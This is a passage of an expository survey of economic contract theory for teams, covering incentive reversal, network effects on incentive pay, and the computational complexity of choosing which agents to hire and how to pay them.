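Bonuses of 10 and 15 get both agents to work only if the second would idle on seeing the first idle. Suppose the principal raises the second agent's bonus from 15 to 31. Working alone now raises his expected bonus by 0.2 × 31 = 6.20, which is more than his cost of 6, so he works whether or not he sees the first agent work. The first agent no longer has to work to keep the second working. His effort now raises the chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.7, which is worth 4 to him at a bonus of 10 and costs him 6. He therefore idles, and the chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

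Raising the first agent's bonus as well may not prevent this. If it goes from 10 to 14, his effort is worth 5.60 to him, still less than it costs him. Both agents then have larger bonuses than before, but fewer of them work. Winter (2009), in *Incentive Reversal*, named the phenomenon and showed that it can happen even when every agent is fully rational. Other economists had explained harmful rewards by psychology, for example by arguing that payment can displace a person's own motivation, but the agents here want only money.

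Even a modest raise for both agents can make one of them stop working. In lecture slides also titled *Incentive Reversal*, Winter (2024) describes two tasks that must both succeed. Each succeeds for certain if its agent works and with probability 0.9 if he idles, and effort costs 1. With bonuses of 5.50 for the first agent and 11 for the second, both work. If the principal raises both bonuses by 15 per cent, the second agent works whatever the first does, so the first idles. The project's chance of success drops from 1 to 0.9, while the principal's expected bonus payments rise from 16.50 to about 17.10.

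The same raise would have had the opposite effect if the agents had chosen at the same time. At the lower bonuses, neither would have worked, because the first agent's bonus was enough only when combined with the threat. At the higher bonuses, the second agent would have worked. A principal who tested the raise on agents who could not see each other might conclude that it increases effort, then introduce it on a production line and reduce effort there.

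Winter proves that, with two agents, reversal is possible if and only if their tasks are complements. For a raise to make the first agent stop working, the second agent must have worked before the raise if the first did and idled otherwise. The second agent's original bonus was therefore large enough to make him work beside a colleague but too small to make him work alone. Such a bonus exists only if the tasks are complements.

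In larger teams of interchangeable agents, reversal can occur whenever some additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the previous one, even if the rest add less. If every additional worker adds more, there are always two pay schemes such that everyone works for the lower bonuses but only one agent works for the higher ones. In the three-agent chain, everyone works and the project is certain to succeed when the bonuses are slightly above 1.14, 1.33 and 2. If the principal raises them to 1.20, 1.40 and 8.10, the third agent works whatever the others do, the other two idle, and the chance of success falls to one in four.

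A fall in one agent's cost of effort can make another agent stop working, just as a rise in pay can. In the project with bonuses of 10 and 15, suppose a new tool cuts the second agent's cost from 6 to 2.90. Working alone is worth 3 to him, so he now works even if the first agent has idled, and the first agent stops working. An AI system that does the second task whether or not the first agent worked would also remove the threat that keeps the first agent working.

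The principal can avoid reversal if she knows which agents depend on the threat. Once the second agent works regardless, the first needs slightly over 15, so bonuses of 16 and 31 get both to work. She could also save money by leaving the second agent's bonus at 15. The danger is greatest when she gives the last agent a raise with little thought for the agents before him. Winter applies the same reasoning to a fund-raiser who approaches donors in turn for a project that needs a minimum sum. If the cause is so attractive that the last donors will give in any case, the first ones may keep their money.

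### Laboratory tests

Goerg, Kube and Zultan's experiment, described in the first section, also tests the case for unequal pay. Effort cost a player 90 Taler, and the table shows what it was worth to him at each pay rate when the players' efforts were complements.

| Taler per unit | Both colleagues idle | One works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 105 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 125 | 175 |

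A player who earns 5 Taler per unit should work whatever the others do. A player who earns 4 can count on him to work, and a player who earns 3 can count on both, so with rates of 3, 4 and 5 the only equilibrium is for all three to work. If all three earned 4, the total would be the same, but nobody would want to work alone and all three might idle. Goerg and colleagues conclude in the published version of 2010 that unequal rewards can make a team more productive by helping its members coordinate, and that this depends heavily on how their efforts combine. The low-paid players' willingness to work under complements supports this. But the players chose at the same time, so the experiment does not test what happens when one player sees another's effort.

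Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?*, ran two experiments on teams whose members move in sequence. Theory predicts incentive reversal in this setting, meaning that larger rewards will lead purely self-interested players to work less. The researchers report supporting evidence from both experiments. *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* (2019) describes two further experiments with students, and reversal occurred in both. In one, 182 students worked in pairs and each played 12 games, for 2,184 observations. In the other, 210 students worked in teams of three, for 420 observations.

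These results suggest that reversal can happen among real people as well as in theory. The evidence is weaker than the number of observations implies, though, because each student supplied several of them and a student's choices in successive games are related. In a laboratory, the experimenter can also create the conditions the theory needs by fixing the order of moves and telling players exactly what their effort is worth. On a real production line, the first worker would have to notice that a colleague's raise had made that colleague willing to work alone.

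### Unequal pay and morale

In Winter's model, agents do not mind if an identical colleague earns twice as much, but real workers may. Suppose resentment adds m to the low-paid agent's cost of effort in the two-agent project. His bonus then has to rise from 15 to (6 + m) / 0.4, so each unit of resentment costs the principal 2.50. Unequal public bonuses remain cheaper than equal ones until m reaches 6, which doubles his cost of effort. This assumes that the principal knows about the resentment and pays for it. If she overlooks it and offers 16, he will idle once m exceeds 0.40.

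Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, measured such resentment in a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India. They randomly assigned small production units to receive either equal daily wages or wages based on each member's earlier productivity. Among workers on the same wage, unequal pay within a unit reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Workers in unequal units also cooperated less well in games after the experiment. But when workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect.

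That exception makes the result more damaging for Winter's scheme, which pays identical agents differently, so the low-paid agent can see no difference in productivity. But the Indian workers received a flat daily wage, so they lost no pay by producing less on a day when they came to work. An agent who works less in Winter's scheme reduces his chance of a bonus. The low-paid players in Bonn had a similar financial reason to work, and most of them did, but their experiment was short and they did not have to work beside better-paid colleagues for a month. Unequal bonuses are therefore safer when colleagues can see that the people who get the larger ones are more productive.

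## How should rewards reflect who influences whom?

So far each agent has either worked or idled, but in most jobs people can also vary how hard they work. When one person's effort changes, several colleagues may adjust their own and then respond to each other's adjustments. Economists model such a team as a network in which each link measures how much one agent's effort changes another's. A principal who strengthens one agent's incentive has to consider how far the effect will spread.

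### How effort spreads through a team

Suppose two agents' efforts are complements, and each agent chooses an effort equal to his own incentive plus half of the other's effort. His incentive, v, is the effort his pay would lead him to choose if the other agent did nothing.

a₁ = v₁ + ½a₂ and a₂ = v₂ + ½a₁

If the principal raises the first agent's incentive by 1, he works 1 unit harder. The second agent responds with an extra 1/2, the first responds to that with an extra 1/4, and so on. The first agent's effort rises by a total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and the second's by 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The team's effort rises by 2, twice the direct effect, although the second agent's pay has not changed. If the efforts were substitutes, so that each agent worked 1/2 unit less for every extra unit the other worked, the first agent's effort would again rise by 4/3, but the second's would fall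 by 2/3, and the team would gain only 2/3.

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou solved this kind of game for any number of agents in *Who's Who in Networks* (2006). Let v list the agents' incentives, a their efforts, and G the strengths of all the links. Then

a = v + Gv + G²v + G³v + … = (I − G)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. Gv is the response of direct neighbours, G²v the response of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The sum is finite only if the links are weak enough for the responses to die out. With two agents, a link of strength 1 in each direction would already make their efforts grow without limit.

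An agent's centrality is the total effort the team adds when his incentive rises by one unit. Suppose three agents sit in a line, with links of one half between neighbours. A unit of incentive for the middle agent raises his own effort by 2 and each neighbour's by 1, so his centrality is 4. A unit for an agent at one end raises his own effort by 1.5, the middle agent's by 1 and the far agent's by 0.5, so his centrality is 3.

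Links can also run one way. Suppose each unit of a manager's effort raises the effort of each of his two subordinates by half a unit, while their effort has no effect on his. His centrality is then 2, and each subordinate's is 1. The principal has to count the influence an agent has on others, which may differ greatly from the influence others have on him.

### The equal-product condition

Dasaratha and colleagues use this method to work out how a principal should divide incentive pay when a team produces one joint result. The agents' efforts determine the team's performance, for example the quality of a product, and performance determines how likely the project is to succeed. The principal sees only the outcome, and limited liability applies. They show that under the best contract, for every agent who receives incentive pay,

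productivity × centrality × responsiveness = the same number

An agent's productivity is how much team performance rises when he works slightly harder and everyone else's effort stays fixed. His centrality now counts performance instead of effort. It equals his own productivity plus the sum, over all colleagues, of the response he causes in each one multiplied by that colleague's centrality. His responsiveness is the value he places on one more euro, divided by how steeply his marginal cost of effort rises.

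To see where the condition comes from, suppose the principal adds a small amount to one agent's success bonus.

1. The agent's return to effort rises. The rise is larger if his effort does more for the team's performance, because he is then more likely to earn the extra money by working, and larger if he values money more.
2. Dividing this rise by the steepness of his marginal cost gives his extra effort.
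3. Multiplying the extra effort by his centrality gives the gain in team performance once his colleagues have responded, and responded to each other.
4. The expected cost of the extra bonus is the extra amount times the probability of success, which is the same whoever receives it.

If the product were larger for one agent than for another, the principal could move a cent from the second to the first and get better performance for the same money. Under the best contract no such move can help, so the products must be equal. Better performance may change how sensitive success is to further improvement, but Dasaratha and colleagues show that this multiplies the gain from every agent's bonus by the same factor, so the principal can ignore it when she divides the money.

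Suppose a specialist with productivity 6 works alone, while two collaborators with productivity 5 each are linked to each other with strength one half. All three are equally responsive. The specialist's centrality is 6, so his product is 6 × 6 = 36. Each collaborator's centrality is 5 / (1 − ½) = 10, so his product is 5 × 10 = 50. The principal should move pay from the specialist to the collaborators, even though the specialist contributes more by himself. If the agents are risk-averse, a collaborator values each further euro less as his bonus grows, which tends to bring the products together. If they care only about expected pay, the specialist may get no bonus.

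The condition applies only among agents who receive incentive pay, so it does not determine which agents should receive none. The best contract must satisfy the condition, but a worse one might too. Dasaratha and colleagues assume that efforts respond smoothly to small changes in pay and that, if there are several equilibria, the agents play the one that is best for the principal.

### Paying for ability or for collaboration

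Productivity enters the product twice, directly and through centrality. A productive agent's effort is worth more to the team, and a given bonus motivates him more because his effort has a greater effect on whether he receives it. Modest differences in productivity between agents can therefore justify large differences in pay.

Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate this with a team of four. Two agents have a standalone productivity of 0.3 and a collaboration parameter of 0.15, which measures how much an agent's effort complements that of the others. The other two have a productivity of 0.15 and a collaboration parameter of 0.3. When complementarities are close to zero, the first pair should receive about sixteen times as much as the second. Their productivity is twice as high and enters the product twice, so at equal pay their product would be four times as high. In the example, an agent's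 marginal utility of money is inversely proportional to the square root of their pay, so it takes a sixteenfold difference in pay to offset the fourfold difference.

As complementarities grow, the gap closes until all four agents receive about the same, and then the collaborators begin to receive more. Near the strongest spillovers the model allows, relative rewards depend only on the collaboration parameter, again squared, and no longer on productivity. In this example, the ratio would approach sixteen to one in the collaborators' favor.

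A principal who overlooked the spillovers would keep paying the able pair sixteen times as much. Dasaratha and colleagues compare her profit with that from the best contract when complementarities in the same team are fairly strong. They conclude that she would miss most of the available profit when success depends steeply on performance. They chose the team's parameters themselves, so the example shows that the loss can be severe but not how often it is.

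In more complicated networks, a well-connected agent's pay is harder to predict because centrality depends partly on pay. An agent with no stake in the result has no reason to work harder when a colleague does, so influencing him has no value until the principal gives him a bonus. Dasaratha and colleagues study agents who have equal standalone productivity and care only about expected pay. In this setting, the principal adjusts bonuses until every agent she pays has the same centrality.

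An agent's pay can fall when one of his links becomes stronger. In the paper's example, agents 1 and 2 have a link of strength 1, and agents 1 and 3 a link of 0.8. If the link between agents 2 and 3 is weaker than 0.2, agent 3 gets nothing and the other two split the bonuses equally. If it rises to 0.4, the paper's formula gives agent 3 about 16 per cent of the total, and agent 2's share drops from 50 to about 39 per cent. Agent 2 receives less because agent 3 is now a useful colleague for agent 1 as well.

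A stronger link never reduces the principal's profit, but it can leave the agents worse off. Agents might therefore avoid a working relationship that would help the team, even if forming it took no effort.

### When agents can replace each other

The links so far have each connected two agents. Dasaratha and colleagues also consider complementarity across a whole team, measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one agent's effort can more easily replace another's. If agents care only about expected pay, each agent who receives a bonus gets one proportional to that agent's weight in production raised to the power of this elasticity. The table shows the formula applied to two agents, one with twice the other's weight.

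| Elasticity of substitution | Bonus of the agent with the larger weight, relative to the other's |
|---|---|
| 0 (performance depends on the lower effort) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| Infinite (efforts are interchangeable) | He receives the whole bonus |

When one agent's effort can easily replace the other's, the principal pays for effort where it does the most good. If performance instead depends on whichever agent does the least, extra effort from one is wasted unless the other matches it, so she pays both the same.

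This result differs from Winter's in the previous section, where complementary tasks called for unequal pay even among identical agents. Winter's principal pays unequally to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone idles, whereas Dasaratha and colleagues assume that the agents coordinate on the better equilibrium. A principal should therefore pay members of a highly complementary team about equally if confident that they will coordinate this way, and unequally otherwise.

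### Making a colleague's work easier

An agent can also make a colleague's work easier without changing what that work produces. For example, a well-prepared analyst makes a meeting less of a burden for the director. In *Contracting With Synergies*, Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2013) study agents whose effort lowers their colleagues' marginal cost of effort.

In the paper's two-agent model, effort ranges from 0 to 1 and the probability of success is the average of the two efforts. Suppose success is worth 100 euros. If neither agent affects the other's costs, the principal can do no better than offer each a bonus of 25 euros, which leads each to choose an effort of 0.25. Now suppose full effort by the first agent would cut the second's cost of effort by 90 per cent, and full effort by the second would cut the first's by 10 per cent. By the paper's formulas, both efforts rise to 0.33, the first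 agent's bonus rises to about 32 euros, and the second's falls to about 23.

The agents make the same effort for different pay. The first agent's effort is more valuable because it helps his colleague, but the second agent's effort is cheaper to obtain because he receives more help. In this model the two effects on effort cancel out, which Edmans and colleagues attribute to the cost function they chose. The difference in pay has a more general reason. An agent with a bonus cares about the result and his own costs, but has no reason to consider his colleague's costs. The principal has to pay the influential agent more to make him work as if he cared about those costs too. Edmans and colleagues argue that if his effort instead made his colleague's effort more productive, the benefit would appear in the team's output and his existing bonus would already reward him for it.

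An agent who becomes more influential always receives a larger bonus. His colleague, whose work is now easier, might receive a larger or a smaller one. In the example, the second agent's bonus would rise only if his own influence were above 50 per cent. Each agent's effort would then make the other's easier, and the principal would gain from strengthening both incentives. Below that level, she reduces the second agent's bonus and spends the money on the first agent's.

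For three agents, Edmans and colleagues add up the influence within each pair. If one pair's total exceeds the other two pairs' totals combined, the agent outside that pair should receive nothing, even if he is just as productive as before and his links to the other two have not weakened. If two divisional managers have links with the chief executive but not with each other, the chief executive should work nearly as hard as both managers together and earn more than either.

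The model offers an alternative to the view of Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2011), who treat a large pay gap between the chief executive and other senior managers as a sign that the chief executive is extracting money from the firm. It shows only that such a gap could be efficient, because the chief executive's effort may reduce the other managers' costs. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the size of that reduction.

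### Why the most central agent may not get the strongest incentive

Incentive pay exposes agents to luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2026) adds this compensation to a model in which colleagues lower each other's cost of effort. Each worker receives a fixed wage plus a share of the firm's output. In this model, the most central workers should get the largest shares only if output is risky enough.

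When risk is low, the firm also has to consider how one worker's incentive affects the cost of motivating the others. If two workers influence the same colleagues, a stronger incentive for one can make it cheaper to strengthen the other's. A cashier in the middle of a line of supermarket checkouts can therefore deserve a stronger incentive than a cashier near one end who is more central in the network of influence. When risk is high, the cost of exposing each worker to luck outweighs these savings, and the firm should give stronger incentives to workers who are more central in that network.

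In the same model, performance pay should rise faster with rank in flatter firms. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues simulated one firm with six levels, in which each manager supervises two people, and another with four levels, in which each manager supervises four. Only a worker's direct supervisor affected his costs. Performance pay rose towards the top of both firms, but faster in the flatter one, where senior managers are fewer steps away from everyone they influence. This matches earlier findings that managers who supervise more people earn more, but those findings only weakly support the theory because such managers may also be more able.

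The advice changes again if the firm needs every worker's contribution. Someone who receives little help from colleagues then finds the work harder and is more tempted to slacken, which can hold back the whole firm. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues find that such workers should have priority over those who influence many others, so pay should mostly make up for the help a worker lacks. If workers' efforts are interchangeable, the firm should mostly reward influence instead.

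### Who belongs in the central position?

A principal who can decide where people work may be able to improve the network instead of just responding to it. Claveria Mayol (2024), in *Moral Hazard with Network Effects*, considers three agents in a line of offices, two with a low cost of effort and one with a high cost. If the high-cost agent has to be in the middle, the principal gives the strongest incentives to the low-cost agents at the ends when influence is weak, and to the high-cost agent when it is strong. If she can choose who sits where, she puts a low-cost agent in the middle however strong the influence is.

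Suppose each unit of an agent's own effort raises his marginal cost by 0.5 if he is low-cost and by 1 if he is high-cost, while each unit of a neighbour's effort lowers it by 0.25. If every agent earns 1 per unit of effort, total effort is about 9.3 with the high-cost agent in the middle and 12.8 with a low-cost agent there. A low-cost agent raises his effort more in response to both his pay and his neighbours' effort, so in the middle he does more to raise their effort in turn. Claveria Mayol demonstrates the preference for low-cost agents only for this line of three and does not prove it for every network.

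Cabrales and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation and Assignment with Networked Competition and Spillovers*, find that either placement can be best. In their model, performance depends on effort and on an advantage agents cannot choose, such as talent. One network determines who competes with whom, and a second lets an agent's advantage spill over to others. Agents work harder in more central positions, but an agent with a larger advantage, whether his own or gained from colleagues, works less. The planner chooses each agent's position and how much weight to give effort in evaluating performance.

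| What matters more for output | Assignment | Weight on effort in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Negative sorting | Lower |
| Advantage | Positive sorting | Higher |

Positive sorting matches the agents with the greatest advantages to the best-connected positions, and negative sorting does the reverse. When advantage matters more, positive sorting lets the strongest agents help as many others as possible. When effort matters more, the same help would be harmful because others would work less, which is presumably why the planner uses negative sorting to strengthen incentives.

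The last column is more surprising because the planner puts less weight on effort when effort matters more for output. The planner uses the evaluation rule to influence how hard people work, so the best rule generally does not weight effort and advantage by their true contributions to output.

In Claveria Mayol's model, agents become more willing to work when a strong colleague sits beside them, whereas in Cabrales and Cheng's they become less willing. A manager would need workplace evidence on which response to expect before moving her best people to the centre. She may also face resistance to the move. Cabrales and Cheng consider assignments that must be pairwise stable, meaning roughly that no two agents would both want to change places. This requirement reduces output by an amount that depends on how intense the competition is.

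### Can the principal know the network?

Claveria Mayol assumes that the principal knows every link. The principal would need somewhat less information to check the equal-product condition, which depends only on how the team responds to small changes from its current position. She would still have to know how much each agent's effort adds to performance, how much he values money, how steeply his cost of effort rises, and how much his effort changes each colleague's return to effort. In a team of ten, that last item covers 45 pairs of colleagues.

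Dasaratha and colleagues suggest that a principal could in theory estimate the links from data on how output changes with the agents' actions. But in a moral hazard problem she cannot observe those actions. If she could measure effort well enough to estimate the links, she could perhaps reward effort directly and would need the links less. Asking the agents is risky because their bonuses depend on their answers, and an agent can lose money when the principal learns that one of his links is strong.

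She could instead raise one agent's bonus and measure the change in the team's results, which includes every response that passes through the network. She could do this without mapping the links, but she would need data from many projects. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 52 per cent with conventional statistical reliability would take nearly 10,000 projects under each pay scheme. That might be possible in a call centre, but it would hardly be possible for a team that launches two products a year.

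Small errors in estimates of the links between agents barely matter in some teams but can badly mislead the principal in others. If two agents have links of strength 0.5 to each other, a unit of incentive for one of them raises their combined effort by 2, and a principal who measures the links as 0.51 expects 2.04. If the true strength is 0.98, the same incentive raises combined effort by 50, but a principal who measures 0.99 expects 100.

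Dasaratha and colleagues prove a general version of this. When spillovers are moderate, the equal-product condition is robust to small errors. But when spillovers are strong and the team consists of groups with few links between them, even a tiny error can lead the principal to strengthen incentives in the wrong group. More links between the groups reduce this risk, because an incentive given to one group then affects the whole team.

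The principal may also not need to know the network. Many firms give everyone in the same job the same contract, whatever their influence on colleagues. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues find that, when output is risky, this lowers profit by an amount roughly proportional to the variance of centrality among the workers who share a contract. If nurses on a ward are about equally central, the hospital loses almost nothing by paying them alike without finding out who influences whom. Detailed knowledge of the network is most valuable in a job category where a few people influence many colleagues and the rest influence hardly anyone.

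## Which agents should be given a paid task at all?

So far the principal has usually wanted every agent to work and looked for the cheapest way to get them to do so. Adding an agent changes everyone else's marginal contribution, and so the bonuses they need. The principal may therefore do better to leave a task unpaid, even when the work is worth more than the effort it takes.

### The profit from a team

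Let v be the value of success to the principal and f(S) the probability of success when the agents in team S work and everyone else idles. She pays each team member the smallest bonus that makes him work, which is his cost of effort cᵢ divided by his marginal contribution, and pays nothing to anyone else. Her expected profit is

f(S) × (v − the sum of cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)] over all i in S)

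Suppose success is worth 60 in the two-task example from the first section, where effort costs each agent 6.

| | Nobody paid | One agent paid | Both paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Substitutes | 6 | 22.50 | 0 |

With complements, two bonuses of 15 leave the principal 30 if the project succeeds, which happens with probability 0.7. With substitutes, each agent needs a bonus of 30, so the bonuses use up the whole value of the project. The second agent's effort is still worthwhile in itself, because it raises the probability of success by 0.2, which is worth 12, and costs him only 6. But it also raises the first agent's expected pay from 7.50 to 21. That increase of 13.50 exceeds the 12 the principal gains, even before the second agent is paid.

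She may even earn more by turning down free help. Suppose a volunteer joins the one paid agent in the substitutes project. The volunteer's work raises the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.3 if the agent idles, but only from 0.5 to 0.55 if the agent works. With the volunteer there, the agent's work adds 0.25 to the probability of success instead of 0.4, so the agent needs a bonus of 24 instead of 15. Expected profit falls from 22.50 to 19.80, and relying on the volunteer alone would bring in only 18. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2009), in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, identified this possibility and proved that it cannot occur when agents are complements.

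### All at once or one at a time

*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) introduced a model for choosing a team in this way. A journal article of the same title (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used it to study how the best team changes with the project's value. The table applies this method to the two-task example.

| | If the principal can observe effort | If she cannot |
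|---|---|---|
| Complements | Hire both above 20 | Hire both above 35 |
| Substitutes | Hire one above 15, both above 30 | Hire one above 18.75, both above 172.50 |

If the tasks are complements, the principal never hires just one agent. The 2012 article proves that when any number of interchangeable agents work on a project that needs every task to succeed, the best team jumps from nobody to everybody as the project becomes more valuable. If one successful task is enough, the principal adds agents one at a time. A small fall in the price of a product could therefore close a whole production line but eliminate only one post in a group of interchangeable researchers.

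The principal loses most from being unable to observe effort when the project's value is close to one of these thresholds. In the complements project, at a value of 35, her profit is 28 per cent of what it would be if she could observe effort. In the substitutes project, it never falls below about 56 per cent. More generally, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent with complements, whereas with substitutes the ratio of her profit when effort is observable to her profit when it is not is at most proportional to the number of agents. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that monitoring may be particularly valuable when tasks are complements.

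When agents differ, hiring the most productive ones can be a mistake. Suppose the principal can hire either Alice or Bob to work with Carol. Effort costs each agent 6, success is worth 60 to the principal, and the probability of success is 0.1 if nobody works and 0.3 if only Carol does.

| Partner | Success if only the partner works | Success if both work | Partner's bonus | Carol's bonus | Expected profit |
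|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.40 | 0.72 | 14.29 | 18.75 | 19.41 |
| Bob | 0.20 | 0.70 | 15 | 12 | 23.10 |

The 2012 article proves that the principal should always prefer one agent to another with the same cost of effort if the first both contributes more and makes everyone else contribute more. Having only one of these advantages does not guarantee that an agent is the better choice. For example, Alice adds more than Bob whether or not Carol works, but Carol adds less when she works with Alice than with Bob, and so needs a larger bonus.

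### Why the search is hard

With two candidates the principal can compare all four possible teams, but with 20 there are about a million teams, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. She needs a fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of candidates.

In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues show that finding the best team is NP-hard even in the additive case, where each agent adds a fixed amount to the probability of success regardless of who else works. No one knows a fast method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In this case, however, a fast method can find a team whose profit is as close to the maximum as the principal likes.

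Other cases are harder because profit behaves much less regularly than the probability of success. An extra worker never makes success less likely in the model, but he can turn a profitable team into a loss-making one. What a fast method can achieve depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Besides the additive, submodular (substitutes) and supermodular (complements) cases, researchers study two broader classes that contain the submodular one:

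- **XOS.** The team can follow one of several plans. Each plan assigns every agent a fixed contribution, and a group's probability of success is the sum of its members' contributions under the plan that suits the group best.
- **Subadditive.** Two groups working together are never more likely to succeed than the sum of their separate probabilities. Every XOS function has this property.

The guarantees below assume that the project cannot succeed if nobody works and that n is the number of candidates.

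| How efforts combine | A fast method can guarantee | No fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Any fraction of the best profit below 1 | The best profit itself |
| Submodular | Some fixed fraction | Every fraction below 1 |
| XOS | Some fixed fraction | Every fraction below 1 |
| Subadditive | 1/n | More than roughly 1/√n |
| Supermodular | No fixed fraction | Any fixed fraction |

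The additive and supermodular limits assume the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The other limits are based on how many questions the principal would have to ask about the project. In a value query, the principal asks how likely a particular team is to succeed. In a demand query, the principal sets a price for each agent and asks which team has the highest probability of success after subtracting its members' prices. Value queries are enough for the submodular guarantee, but the XOS guarantee needs demand queries.

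### How a fast method finds a good team

Dütting and colleagues' method for submodular and XOS projects uses prices only for planning, and nobody pays them. The value of success is normalized to 1, and q is the best team's probability of success. The principal does not know q, but she can try a range of guesses.

1. Give each agent a price of ½√(cᵢq), so that agents with higher costs are more expensive.
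2. Use a demand query to find the team with the highest probability of success after subtracting prices. The best team's prices add up to at most q/2, so the chosen team's probability of success is at least q/2.
3. Each chosen agent must add at least his price to the probability of success, or the team would do better without him. This limits the bonus he needs.
4. The team may still be so large that its bonuses cost too much in total. Remove agents until its probability of success lies between q/64 and q/32. With submodular projects, removing an agent never makes the others contribute less. With XOS projects it can, but a careful choice of whom to remove keeps each remaining contribution at no less than half its former size.
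5. The bonuses now take at most half the value of success, so the principal keeps at least q/128, which is at least 1/128 of the best possible profit.

This sketch assumes that no single agent matters much. However, a profitable team can include one agent, but not more, who would have to be paid over half the value of success even if he worked alone. The full method therefore also considers hiring each agent on his own, and its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

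Dütting and colleagues prove that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best profit with submodular projects. They hide a group of good agents among four times as many bad ones, so that guaranteeing more than about 97 per cent of the best profit would require finding a small team that contains at least half of the good agents. Asking about a large team reveals nothing, and asking about a small one helps only if it happens to contain unusually many good agents. Such teams are so rare that the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of candidates. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) shows that fast methods that use only value queries cannot guarantee even 70 per cent of the best profit, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

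Choosing a team is harder still when agents are complements. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (2023) shows this by relating team selection to the problem of finding a tightly connected group in a network. An agent may be useless alone but valuable alongside certain others, so the principal cannot build a good team by judging candidates one by one. The result holds even when all agents have the same cost of effort, because the principal still has to work out which of them belong together. This is consistent with the simple all-or-nothing rule for interchangeable agents, where the principal only has to choose how many to hire.

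### What a guarantee is worth

Suppose the best team would earn the principal 1,000 euros from a submodular project. According to *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2025), earlier work guaranteed her about 1/642 of this, or 1.56 euros. The paper's own method raised the guarantee to 1/468, or 2.14 euros. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* raises it to roughly 1/6.13, or 163 euros, using only value queries.

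These guarantees are minimums for the least favourable project in the class. On the projects a firm actually has, a method with a guarantee of 1/468 might almost always find the best team, and a method with a better guarantee might do worse. Each method's guarantee stays the same however many candidates there are. The simplest rule, which is to hire only the agent who would be most profitable alone, guarantees 1/n with n candidates, so its guarantee shrinks as candidates are added. For six candidates it guarantees 167 euros, slightly more than the best of the three methods, but with so few candidates the principal should just compare all 64 teams.

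Impossibility results need to be read with the same care. They show that every fast method fails on some project, often one built to hide the good team, but a real manager may know from experience who works well together. Some also rule out nothing for teams of ordinary size. For XOS projects with n candidates, *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* proves that value queries alone cannot guarantee more than 4/n^(1/6) of the best profit. This limit is below 100 per cent only with more than 4,096 candidates, and it is still 40 per cent with a million.

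A more practical weakness is that all of these methods assume the principal gets correct answers to her questions. She may have no data on a team that has never worked together. If she hires both agents in the substitutes project and thinks each adds 0.25 when he adds 0.2, she will offer 24 instead of 30, and at least one agent will idle. The guarantee of a fraction of the best profit does not cover such errors.

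Aharoni and colleagues also ask whether the team that is most profitable for the principal produces high welfare, which they define as the value of the expected result minus everyone's cost of effort. The highest profit is always at least a fifth of the highest welfare that any affordable team can produce if the project is submodular, but it can be an arbitrarily small fraction if the project is supermodular. A public agency that hires for a supermodular project as if it were maximising profit might therefore choose a team that produces far less welfare than the best one it could afford.

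### Budgets and equal pay

A principal often cannot spend as much on bonuses as the profit formula recommends. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit under a cap on total bonuses if the project is submodular or XOS. At worst, cutting the budget reduces the best profit roughly in proportion, as long as the smaller budget can still pay for any single agent. The principal can keep the agents who contribute most relative to their pay and drop the rest.

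Complements offer no such protection. In the complements project with a value of 60, each agent needs 15 to work if both are paid, and 30 if only one is. A budget of 29 therefore buys no effort, and expected profit drops from 21 to 6.

Equal pay is another common restriction. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) gives the example of Suma Wholefoods, a British wholesaler that pays everyone the same because it regards every worker as a co-owner. Suppose success is worth 60, one agent adds 0.4 to its probability at a cost of 6, and another adds 0.3 at a cost of 0.9. To be willing to work, they need bonuses of 15 and 3 for success, which leave an expected profit of 29.4. If both must receive 15, expected profit falls to 21.

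*Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) measures the largest possible loss from equal pay by dividing the best profit with unrestricted pay by the best profit with equal pay. For every class of projects up to XOS, this ratio grows at most in proportion to log n / log log n, which rises only from about 3.6 for a thousand candidates to 5.3 for a million. With subadditive projects, however, the ratio can grow at least as fast as √n.

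Equal pay also makes the additive problem easy to solve exactly. The principal can try each agent's required bonus as the common rate, rank the agents willing to work at that rate by their contribution, and decide how far down the list to hire. With 50 candidates, she needs at most 2,500 comparisons instead of 10¹⁵. Equal pay loses this advantage beyond the additive case, because the known hardness proofs use projects whose best contract already pays all team members equally.

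### Candidates who arrive in turn, and agents with several actions

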